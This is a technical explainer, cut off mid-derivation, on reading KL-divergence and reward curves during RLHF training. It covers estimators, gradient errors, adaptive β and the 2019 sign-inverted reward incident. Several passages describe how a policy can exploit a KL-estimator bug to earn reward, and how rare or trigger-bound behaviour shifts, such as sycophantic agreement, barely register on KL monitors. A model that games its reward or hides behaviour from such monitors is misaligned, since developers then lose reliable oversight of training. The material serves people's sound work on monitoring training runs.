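# KL divergence and reward scores as warning signs during reinforcement learning from feedback

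## What do the KL and reward curves measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its own output. After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model can assign a probability to any continuation of a prompt, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. RLHF shifts those probabilities towards responses that people rate highly. Developers use much the same method with automatic checks instead of human ratings, mostly for mathematics and code.

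In supervised training, engineers can track progress using the loss on held-out data. In reinforcement learning, the loss can fluctuate while the model improves, so they need other metrics. The *Training FAQ*, an older part of the documentation for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, recommends starting with the mean reward and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model in training and a reference model. The reward is a proxy for quality, and the KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from where it started.

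### The training loop

A typical project has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples that people wrote. They then collect pairs of responses, ask people which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the choice. The third stage is reinforcement learning. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) carried out all three stages in an open reproduction of an early OpenAI summarisation project, described in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

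The reward model gives each response a single number, r. Its training loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A mean score of 3 is therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline from the same reward model.

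Reinforcement learning starts with two copies of the fine-tuned model. One is the *policy* (π), whose weights change. The other is the *reference policy* (ρ), which stays frozen. One pass through the loop, as Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, of a 2026 course on RLHF, sets it out, runs roughly like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample responses to them from the current policy.
2. Score each whole response with the reward model.
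3. Run the same responses through the reference policy and record the probability it gives to each token.
4. Subtract a penalty at each token where the policy gives a higher probability than the reference does (and add a bonus where it gives a lower one).
5. Work out the *advantage* of each token or response, which is how much better it did than expected.
6. Change the policy's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become likelier and the others less likely. Go back to step 1 with the new policy.

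Huang and colleagues show one response in which the final token receives the reward model's score of 4.5, while every other token receives only its own KL penalty.

The common algorithms differ mainly in steps 5 and 6. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward still to come, and the advantage measures how far the outcome exceeded that prediction. PPO also clips the update. With the usual setting of 0.2, pushing a token's probability more than 20% past its value at sampling time brings no further gain. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses score 1 and the other two score 0, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively.

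Scores of exactly 1 and 0 usually come from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks a response right or wrong, for example by comparing its final answer with a known solution. The verifier replaces the reward model in step 2, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

### The penalised reward and its optimum

The recipe goes back to Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, who trained a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. For a prompt x and a response y, their policy maximised

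R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r is the raw score, R is the penalised reward, and the KL coefficient β sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalised. If the policy makes a response four times as likely as the reference does, the log of that ratio is about 1.39, so with β at 0.05 the response loses about 0.07 points. A response that the policy makes less likely than the reference does gets a small bonus.

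Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty for several purposes. It keeps some variety in the output, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, they asked the labellers to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Hugging Face's FAQ gives a simple example of what can happen without the penalty, in which a model fills its text with exclamation marks or emojis because the reward model gives high scores to them.

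The policy that maximises the average of R has a known form:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The optimal policy π_opt is the reference policy ρ with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score r, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If Z is the rescaling constant, then r = β log(Z π_opt/ρ). Substituting this into the average of R gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π_opt. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π_opt maximizes the average of R.

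Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated score is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. Without the penalty, the prior has no effect, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues note that this would be bad even with a perfect reward, because the model could write only one thing.

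Because the relationship is exponential, one extra point of score multiplies a response's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, when β is 0.05. If scores under the reference policy followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum would lie 200 nats (defined below) from the reference, far beyond the KL that practitioners usually tolerate. This idealised case suggests that the KL of a real run often depends as much on when training stops as on β. Ziegler and colleagues found something similar on a task where they could estimate the optimum. After two million sampled continuations, their policies still earned noticeably less reward than the best possible at the same KL, and longer training closed most of the gap.

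Nothing in the derivation requires r to be a good measure of anything. The formula holds just as well for a mistaken score.

### KL divergence, in nats

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average of the log ratio in the penalty, taken over responses that the policy itself writes:

KL(π, ρ) = E_{y∼π} log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. At 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more likely under the policy than under the reference. The divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so it gives much more weight to responses the policy has started producing than to those it has stopped producing. The plotted value is an estimate from a batch of samples and can be negative, although the true divergence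 cannot.

A model writes token by token, so the log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios at its tokens. *Per-token KL*, measured at one position, is therefore easy to confuse with *sequence KL*, measured over the full response. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats on one of their tasks, with continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. Over a chain of reasoning 10,000 tokens long, the same 10 nats would be 0.001 nats per token. The model has changed its wording almost everywhere in the short continuation, but may have made only a handful of different choices in the long one. A KL figure is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the response length and whether the figure is a sum or a mean.

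### The dashboard

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the page for TRL's PPO code, lists four metrics that correspond to the terms of the formula. The right-hand column below gives a made-up example with β at 0.05, the library's default.

| Metric | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `objective/scores` | mean raw score | 3.0 |
| `objective/kl` | mean KL from the reference, summed over tokens | 20 nats |
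| `objective/non_score_reward` | β times the summed KL | 1.0 |
| `objective/rlhf_reward` | raw score minus that penalty | 2.0 |

When β is fixed, the first two rows determine the other two. The four curves therefore provide only two measurements, and agreement among them is not extra confirmation.

The score curve can also include penalties that have little to do with the reward model. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any response that does not end with an end-of-text token, and Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to continuations without a full stop in the required range. Part of an early rise in the score may therefore come from the policy learning to avoid these penalties by finishing its sentences.

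Hugging Face calls `objective/rlhf_reward` the ultimate objective of the training and advises users who are debugging that it "should keep going up" if all is well. This is sound advice for checking the optimiser. PPO is supposed to raise the penalised reward, so if the curve sinks, something in the loop is probably broken. By the derivation above, the penalised reward cannot exceed β log Z, averaged over prompts, so a curve that flattens late in a run may only be near that ceiling. The curve can also rise while the text gets worse. Two of the smaller models that Huang and colleagues trained reached a higher penalised reward, at a KL of about 50 and 85 nats, but a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

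The older FAQ also includes a rule to keep KL between 0 and 10. It gives no derivation, and the generation settings on the same page cap responses at 32 tokens. A limit of 10 nats is loose for a 32-token response but much tighter per token for a response of thousands of tokens, so it makes little sense to apply it unchanged to current reasoning models.

Lambert points out that PPO code subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO code usually computes advantages from the raw scores and adds the KL term to the loss separately. The `reward` curve in TRL's GRPO trainer therefore shows a raw score, and the trainer has no curve equivalent to `objective/rlhf_reward`. The same β also has a different effect in GRPO, because it weighs KL against scores already divided by their standard deviation.

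### Three different things called KL

Engineers use "KL" for at least three comparisons. Here it means only the distance between the policy and its frozen reference, which accumulates over the whole run.

PPO code also tracks the distance between the policy and its own previous version. TRL logs this as `policy/approxkl_avg`, and its documentation distinguishes it from `objective/kl`. Because it measures only the size of each update, a policy can move very far from the reference through many small updates in one direction without anything unusual appearing in this curve. The related metric `val/ratio`, the mean ratio of new to old probabilities, should stay around 1.0. Values such as 2 or 0.1 mean that the updates are too drastic.

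A KL divergence reported on a dashboard may also reflect a mismatch between two pieces of software. Many teams generate responses with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients in a separate training framework. Both are meant to run the same model, but Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains that differences in numerical precision and hardware optimisation lead them to assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, which can destabilise training. This mismatch would exist even if training had never changed the policy, and the reward doesn't cause it, so the remedy is to correct the code or the gradient.

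### Holding KL at a target

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore let β vary. At each step t they computed a relative error and adjusted the coefficient:

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

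If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the relative error is 0.5, clipping reduces it to 0.2, and β, the weight on the KL penalty, rises by 2%. When KL is below the target, β falls. Each step can change β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 steps. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" set targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, and kept β constant for summarisation, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

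Such a controller is designed to hold the KL at its target, so the KL curve can stay flat even when the reward is pushing the policy hard towards strange text. β has to rise to counter that pressure. The penalised reward also becomes harder to interpret, because it drops whenever β rises, even if the score and the KL are unchanged. Anyone who runs an adaptive β should plot β as well.

### What a healthy run looks like

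At the first step the policy and the reference are the same model, so KL is zero and the penalised reward equals the raw score. Lambert describes a healthy run as one in which mean reward trends steadily upward and KL rises gradually from 0 to somewhere between 2 and 5. Lambert's signs of an unhealthy run are spikes, oscillation or a plateau in the reward, and a KL that rises rapidly past 10 or stays at 0. Lambert calls these ranges illustrative and adds that thresholds depend on the model, the task and the algorithm.

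The flat KL is perhaps the clearest signal in that list, since a policy that does not change is not learning. The plateau is a less certain signal because the penalised reward has a ceiling. Lambert also recommends using held-out benchmarks, reading samples, and tracking response length and entropy (a measure of how varied the output is). A steady increase in length can mean that the policy is being rewarded for length alone. Hugging Face also recommends reading the generations, because some faults that are very hard to find in the metrics are obvious in the text.

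### Runs without a KL penalty

Some training runs have no KL curve. TRL's GRPO trainer sets β, the coefficient on the KL term, to 0.0 by default. This departs from the original GRPO paper, and Hugging Face justifies the change by citing several studies in which the KL term proved inessential. According to the same page, the *kl* metric is "Logged only if beta is nonzero," so a user who keeps the defaults gets a reward curve but no KL curve. This is not a rare case, since the mid-2026 overview in Hugging Face's *TRL* marks the GRPO trainer as stable and the PPO trainer as experimental.

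The reason is partly memory. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, for another popular fine-tuning library, states that when β is 0.0 the software doesn't load a reference model, which saves memory and time. Lambert estimates that the reference copy takes up about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. The policy still drifts without a reference model, but the software can't measure how far.

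Recipes use different values of the KL coefficient β. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* sets it to zero for reproducing GSPO, a GRPO variant that works with whole-sequence probabilities. A recipe in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for reasoning training in the style of DeepSeek-R1 sets it to 0.001. A coefficient that small restrains the policy very little, but TRL still loads the reference model and logs the KL curve because the coefficient is not zero. A team that wants to see the drift without penalizing it much can do the same, or can save checkpoints and compute the divergence from the starting model afterwards.

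## How accurate is the KL figure, and which changes does it miss?

The plotted KL is estimated from sampled responses, because the policy has far too many possible responses to sum over. The estimate is usually good, but it is badly wrong when the sampled tokens did not really come from the policy, and the error can then raise the policy's reward without any improvement in its responses. Some of the changes a team would most want to know about would barely affect even an exact KL.

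### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared the three formulas that most training code now uses. (Schulman is one of the inventors of PPO.) For each sampled token, let q be the probability the reference gave it divided by the probability the policy gave it, so q = ρ/π. Then

k1 = −log q

k2 = (log q)² / 2

k3 = q − 1 − log q

The first estimator, k1, is the log ratio from the definition of KL. Its average over many samples is exactly right, but a single value is negative whenever the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference does. The second, k2, is never negative, but its average is only approximately right. The third, k3, adds q − 1 to k1, where q is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Over tokens that the policy samples, q averages to 1, because the policy's probabilities cancel and leave the sum of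 the reference's, so the extra term doesn't shift the average. The term tends to be high when k1 is low, which reduces the noise, and k3 can't be negative because log q is never larger than q − 1.

If a vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5 while the reference gives A 0.25 and B 0.75, the true KL is 0.144 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the sample is A (q = 0.5) | Value if the sample is B (q = 1.5) | Average |
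|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

Both k1 and k3 have the right average, but the k3 values lie much closer to it.

How much this helps depends on how far apart the two distributions are. Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true KL would take about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations were much closer, at 2 times the true KL for k1 and about 1.7 times for k2 and k3, but k2 was off by 25% on average. So k3 looks like the best choice when the policy has hardly moved, which is usually the case at any single token position.

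### Whole responses are harder

k3 can be much worse than the plain estimator, k1, over a whole response, because small differences add up. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured this on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and compared the estimators using the reference model's probabilities for entire reviews. The true KL was about 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the whole-response version of k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

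The trouble comes from responses that the policy now almost never writes. The policy still occasionally produced a negative review, which the reference model was far more likely to write, so q was enormous. A response that is e¹⁰ times more likely under the reference than under the policy adds −10 to the sum for k1 and about 22,000 to the sum for k3. Amini and colleagues show that the variance has no upper limit for some prompts, and they attribute the low average to numerical instability in computing q − 1. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) switched to k2 because of the same exponential term when training models that generate text by a different process.

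Amini and colleagues propose a remedy that uses information the model has already computed. At each position the policy produces probabilities for the entire vocabulary, but k1 uses only the one for the sampled token. Their estimator instead calculates the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at every position and adds these up along the sampled response, a technique called Rao-Blackwellization. The resulting estimate is correct on average, can't be negative, and had a standard deviation of 0.11 in the same test. It also helped in training. They trained 18 models with each estimator, and 76% of the models with the best reward at a given KL had used the new one.

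For someone who only wants to read the curve, though, an error of 0.16 on 6.76 is small, at about 2%. Sampling noise matters in small batches and in the first steps, when the true KL is close to zero, but it is rarely a reason to distrust a reading of several nats.

Rounding can also distort early KL readings. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that when the policy and the reference almost agree, standard code can round their log probabilities to the same number and return a KL of exactly zero. This happens at 32-bit precision for differences of around one part in a hundred million, and Amos tested the arithmetic rather than its effect on training. Lower precision loses larger differences. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent numbers between 8 and 16 in steps of 1/16, so a program that stored a log probability near −10 in that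 format would lose any shift smaller than about 0.03 nats. The average drift per token in a long reasoning run may be smaller than that.

### A correct value with the wrong gradient

Training code also uses KL to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. This requires the *gradient*, which shows how to change the weights to lower KL. An estimator can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. KL depends on the policy both through the log ratio and through which responses the policy samples. Software that differentiates the estimate treats the samples as fixed, so it leaves out the second effect.

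Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what happens when each formula is differentiated. In the two-token example, suppose the policy has one adjustable number, the log odds of A over B. The true KL rises by 0.275 nats per unit of this number. Differentiating k1 gives +0.5 when the sample is A and −0.5 when it is B, which averages to zero. Differentiating k2 gives the correct average, 0.275, even though k2 gets the value of the KL wrong. Differentiating k3 gives an average of 0.25, which is the gradient of KL(ρ, π), the divergence with the two models swapped. Researchers often call this the forward KL and the usual KL(π, ρ) the reverse KL. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives this mismatch between which estimators get the value right and which get the gradient right.

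A penalty on the forward KL still pulls the policy towards the reference, but the exponential formula for the best policy no longer applies. Tang and Munos show that the best policy is instead βρ/(λ − r), where r is the score and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. GRPO code that puts k3 in the loss therefore solves a slightly different problem from the one in its documentation.

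A loss that adds up a separate KL term for each token gives only part of the gradient of the full sequence KL. It ignores how an early token affects which later tokens the policy will write, and therefore how far the policy will diverge from the reference model on those later tokens.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested whether these errors matter in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with k1 and k3, each either subtracted from the reward, as in PPO, or added to the loss, as in GRPO. Of these four combinations, only subtracting k1 from the reward gives a correct gradient on average.

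| Estimator and place | Gradient correct on average? | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | yes | stable |
| k1 in the loss | no (averages to zero) | unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | no | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | no (forward KL) | stable |

The two-token example helps explain the collapse with k3 in the reward. In that example, the average pull towards the reference is 0.025, a tenth of what it should be, because the extra q − 1 almost cancels the useful part. A token that the policy has made far too unlikely also gets a huge penalty, which pushes its probability down further when it should rise. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to this combination of bias and variance.

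Of the two stable set-ups, the one with k1 in the reward did better. With β at 0.05, its accuracy on Qwen was higher by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training topic. Llama gained more on mathematics (16%) than on science (under 4%). The direction of the difference seems reliable across the two models, but its size seems much less reliable.

A dashboard may not show any of this, because it plots the value of KL and not its gradient. With k1 in the loss, the curve can be accurate while the penalty only adds noise. Tang and Munos ran a small simulation of updates meant to minimise KL, and KL rose when they differentiated k1 in this way. Someone who saw KL rise in a real run would probably raise β, which would only add more noise.

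### When the samples come from an older policy

Everything so far assumes that the current policy generated the sampled tokens. In practice, they often come from a policy that is some steps out of date, because teams take several updates on the same batch or let one group of machines generate text while another trains. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that all three estimators then become biased. It proposes a hybrid with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2, but this also assumes samples from the current policy.

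*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes another repair: multiplying k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. This corrects both the average value and the gradient. The report identifies a problem with the uncorrected k3 when the current policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does. The factor 1 − q in the gradient of k3 is then very large in magnitude, so a few such tokens can dominate an update.

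A KL penalty can help even when its gradient is incorrect. In a second set of experiments, Shah and colleagues trained on responses up to 20 updates old, a setting where neither k1 in the reward nor k3 in the loss has a correct gradient. Both still kept training stable, while runs without a KL term were unstable.

### How the estimate goes negative

The true KL can't be negative, but a k1 estimate slightly below zero in the first few steps is ordinary noise. If the estimate keeps falling, the generation code is usually not sampling tokens according to the policy's own probabilities.

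Hugging Face names two settings that do this. The first is top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each position and samples from those. Suppose k is 2, and the reference gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.45 each, with the last 0.10 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. The policy then flattens its distribution, so that A and B have 0.10 each and the other 0.80 is spread over thousands of tokens. A and B are still the top two, so the sampler still picks each half the time. The text hasn't changed, but each sampled token now contributes log(0.10/0.45), or about −1.5, to the KL estimate.

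If every position in a 32-token response looked like this, the dashboard would show a KL of −48 nats, while the true KL would be about +44.

The penalised reward subtracts β times the estimate, so a negative estimate becomes a bonus. With β at 0.05, the flattened policy gains 2.4 points for text that the reward model scores the same as before. The optimiser treats these points the same as points for better writing, and Hugging Face notes that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the task. Because the estimate has no lower bound, the policy can keep lowering the probabilities of the sampled tokens, which increases the bonus until it outweighs the reward model's score.

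A forced minimum length has a similar effect. The generation code blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. If the policy moves 99% of its probability onto that blocked token, where the reference gave it 1%, every other token becomes about a hundred times less likely. The sampler must still choose one of them, and each choice adds −4.6 to the estimate. Twenty forced tokens would earn 4.6 points at the same β. (Hugging Face's own explanation has the policy making the end token unlikely and the others likely. That would push the estimate up, so the profitable move must be the opposite one.)

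The fix is to sample from the model's unmodified distribution, without top-k sampling, nucleus sampling, or a minimum length. Nucleus sampling discards unlikely tokens much as top-k does. TRL warns users when the KL estimate starts to go negative, but it may already be far below zero by then. The forum post *Unstable PPO training* quotes the warning at −5,529.82.

Switching to k3 removes the negative numbers without fixing their cause. In the top-k example, k3 gives about +2.0 per token, when the true figure is 1.36. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates KL only on tokens sampled from the policy. On any others it remains non-negative but measures neither KL(π, ρ) nor KL(ρ, π). This arguably makes k3 worse for monitoring, because its curve still looks reasonable where k1 would show an impossible negative value.

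### How much selection fits into a few nats

If the KL estimate is sound, *best-of-n sampling* is one way to get a sense of how large 2 or 6 nats is. Without any training, this method draws n responses from the reference model, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. The kept responses follow a new distribution, which has a KL from the reference like any other policy.

To calculate it, rank the reference's responses by score and let u be the fraction that score below a given response. For a random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has a u at most some value t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the log of that density gives

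KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16 this is about 1.8 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 5.9.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Drawing more samples can at most make the model always give the better output, so its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every response is very unlikely and n is not too large, as with long free-form text. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) later extended the bound using a different method.

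Solving the formula for n shows how much a policy can change at a modest KL. Lambert calls 2 to 5 nats healthy, a range that corresponds to always keeping the best of about 19 reference responses at the low end and the best of about 400 at the high end. Ten nats, the top of the range in Hugging Face's FAQ, corresponds to the best of about 60,000. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n beats a fresh reference response at most n/(n + 1) of the time when both are judged by the same score. For n = 16 that limit is 94%, so a policy can win about 94% of comparisons on its reward model after moving less than 2 nats.

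This conversion compares only distance. A trained policy at 5.9 nats may write nothing like the best of 1,000 samples, because most of its KL could come from changes that don't affect the score, such as a new habit of opening with a heading.

The direction of the divergence also matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees* gives the forward KL of best-of-n as at most n − 1 − log n, which is about 992 nats for n = 1,000, compared with 5.9 for the reverse KL. The forward KL is so much larger because it averages over the reference model's responses, nearly all of which have become extremely rare. The usual curve, which plots the reverse KL, hardly reflects this loss.

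### Rare and concentrated changes

A policy could change completely on one kind of prompt without moving the average KL much. Suppose that on 1 prompt in 1,000 the policy now always gives a particular response, to which the reference assigned a log probability of −20, or about one chance in 485 million. The KL on that prompt is 20 nats, which adds only 0.02 nats to the average over all prompts.

Nobody would notice a rise of 0.02 nats on a curve at 5, and the noise in the estimate is several times larger. With 512 random prompts per batch, about 60% of batches would not include the prompt at all, and the KL of a batch that included it once would rise by 0.04 nats. If the training prompts never include the trigger, the behaviour adds nothing to the logged KL, whatever the policy would do when it met the trigger later.

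The change can also affect every prompt but appear only rarely. Suppose the policy gives that same response 1% of the time, whatever the prompt, and otherwise behaves as before. The response has become nearly 5 million times likelier, but KL has risen by only about 0.14 nats. If the response is harmful, 1% may be far more than a developer would accept.

Behaviours that were already common in the reference model take little KL to adopt. If the reference did something with probability p, the policy needs a KL of only −log p to do it every time. For example, a policy that always agrees with a user's mistaken claim is 0.69 nats from a reference that agreed half the time, and 3 nats from one that agreed one time in twenty. KL depends on how unlikely the new behaviour was under the reference, and a base model trained on the internet would give many undesirable responses a fairly high probability.

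If the dashboard shows a per-token mean, longer responses lower the figure further. Twenty nats is 0.04 per token over a 500-token response and 0.01 over 2,000 tokens, so a policy that writes longer answers can bring the per-token curve down while its sequence KL stays the same. The mean also doesn't show where the change is. Those 20 nats might come from a slight shift of style in every sentence, or they might all come from one token near the start, where the policy used to decline a request and now complies.

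KL shows roughly how much the policy has changed on the training prompts, but even a more accurate estimate wouldn't show whether the change was an improvement. The formula uses only the two models' probabilities and takes no account of what the responses say. Keeping the *worst* of 16 responses gives the same 1.8 nats as keeping the best, because reversing the ranking leaves the integral unchanged. The same figure could also come from a policy that has learned to check its arithmetic or from one that has started repeating a stock phrase.

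### KL as a sign of forgetting

Even so, the amount of change may be worth knowing, because a model that moves far from its starting point may lose abilities that the new training did not target, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that KL predicts how much a model forgets.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning on written answers or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They varied the settings to get dozens of models, which they tested on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, coding and instruction following. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of their old abilities. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights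 responses the model already produces, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model, while supervised examples can move the model far from it.

A much smaller experiment tested whether KL itself was behind the difference. It trained a three-layer network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and measured how well the network still recognised items of clothing. At this scale, hundreds of networks could be trained to the end. A curve fitted to KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and networks from both kinds of training fell on the same curve. Measures of how much the weights had changed predicted forgetting far less well, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58.

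The most convincing evidence comes from an intervention that used supervised training on the labelling closest in KL to the original network, chosen from all those that would give perfect accuracy on odd and even. Networks trained this way forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning. This shouldn't have happened if reinforcement learning protected old knowledge for some reason unrelated to KL.

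For the language models the fit was looser, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to measurement noise. Some of that fit may also come from the contrast between the two training methods, since supervised training moved the models much further and made them forget much more. A good overall fit therefore doesn't show that KL can rank reinforcement learning runs by how much they forget, which is what someone monitoring training would need.

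The study also uses a slightly different KL from the one on the dashboard. It uses the forward KL, averaged over the original model's responses to prompts from the new task. In the digit experiment, reverse KL predicted the loss of old skills almost as well, with an R² of 0.93, but the study reports no such comparison for the language models. It acknowledges that it does not explain why a larger shift on the new task should damage old skills, that it tested only models of moderate size, and that it did not cover reinforcement learning on outdated samples. Every reward in the study was also a correct check of success, so the results do not show what KL would predict when the reward is wrong.

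A separate study, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), found a weaker version of the same relationship. It also reports that GRPO moves a model less and makes it forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. But across all its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit. KL was estimated from just 100 examples, which may have weakened the measured correlation. In some comparisons, a larger KL did not go with more forgetting.

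On this evidence, an unusually high KL is a good reason to rerun the old benchmarks, but a low KL is a weaker reason to skip them, particularly for an ability that few training prompts use.

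## Would an inverted reward show up in the curves?

In 2019 OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT-2 model on a reward with the wrong sign. Ziegler and colleagues report that a bug introduced during a code reorganisation caused the error. The model was supposed to continue book excerpts in a positive, happy tone, but it quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt was. Labellers had been told to treat explicit content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so it scored highest under the flipped reward.

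The text was also fluent. Ziegler and colleagues note that a flipped reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and training still kept the model close to natural language. Flipping the penalty alone would encourage drift, but the two flips would cancel for the penalty if the flipped "reward" was the whole penalised reward, r − β log(π/ρ). Only the score r would then be inverted. The forum user Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, reconstructs the bug in the same way and suggests that one deleted minus sign could have caused it, if the program used the faulty code in both places. This reconstruction is a guess, since OpenAI never published the details.

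The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only once training had finished. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, could have prevented it by letting any labeller halt the run. This implies that labellers were reading the output during training. In the project's online set-up, people compared new samples throughout a run, and the program retrained the reward model on their choices 19 times. If the faulty run worked this way, the labellers' disapproval would have kept the reward model accurate about explicit text, so the inverted reward would have continued to favour it.

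Ziegler and colleagues do not report what the reward and KL curves of that run looked like, and neither does OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). But the equations make it fairly clear how such curves would behave.

### Four combinations of signs

The optimiser can receive the score with the right or the wrong sign, and the same goes for the KL term.

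| Score | KL term | Likely text |
|---|---|---|
| correct | penalises drift | fluent and good |
| inverted | penalises drift | fluent and bad |
| correct | rewards drift | gibberish |
| inverted | rewards drift | gibberish |

When the KL term rewards drift, it soon outweighs the score. If the policy always writes a token that the reference gives a probability of one in 485 million, that token adds 20 nats to the KL term. The 2019 continuations were 24 tokens long, so a policy that wrote only such tokens would reach 480 nats, which adds 24 points to the reward with β at 0.05. The scores in that project had a standard deviation of 1, so no improvement in tone could add as much.

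This runaway may start slowly. KL is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference, so its gradient there is zero, and at first only the score moves the policy. The further the policy then drifts, the more strongly the KL term pushes it away from the reference. An adaptive controller makes the runaway worse because it raises β when KL is above target, which now increases the reward for drift.

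Text can become incoherent when the KL term is missing. Ziegler and colleagues print a sample from a run without a penalty that includes "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". A KL term with the wrong sign should do at least as much damage, and a KL in the hundreds of nats would be hard to miss. An inverted reward score with a working penalty is much harder to notice.

### Why KL barely registers the sign

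The best policy for a score r and a KL coefficient β is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). With an inverted score, the weight becomes exp(−r/β). Both belong to one family,

π_λ(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(λ r(x, y)),

where λ is 1/β for the correct sign and −1/β for the inverted one. For a single prompt, let K(λ) be the log of the average of exp(λr) over the reference's responses. The log ratio of the two policies is then λr − K(λ). The average score under π_λ is the derivative K′(λ), so

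KL(π_λ, ρ) = λK′(λ) − K(λ).

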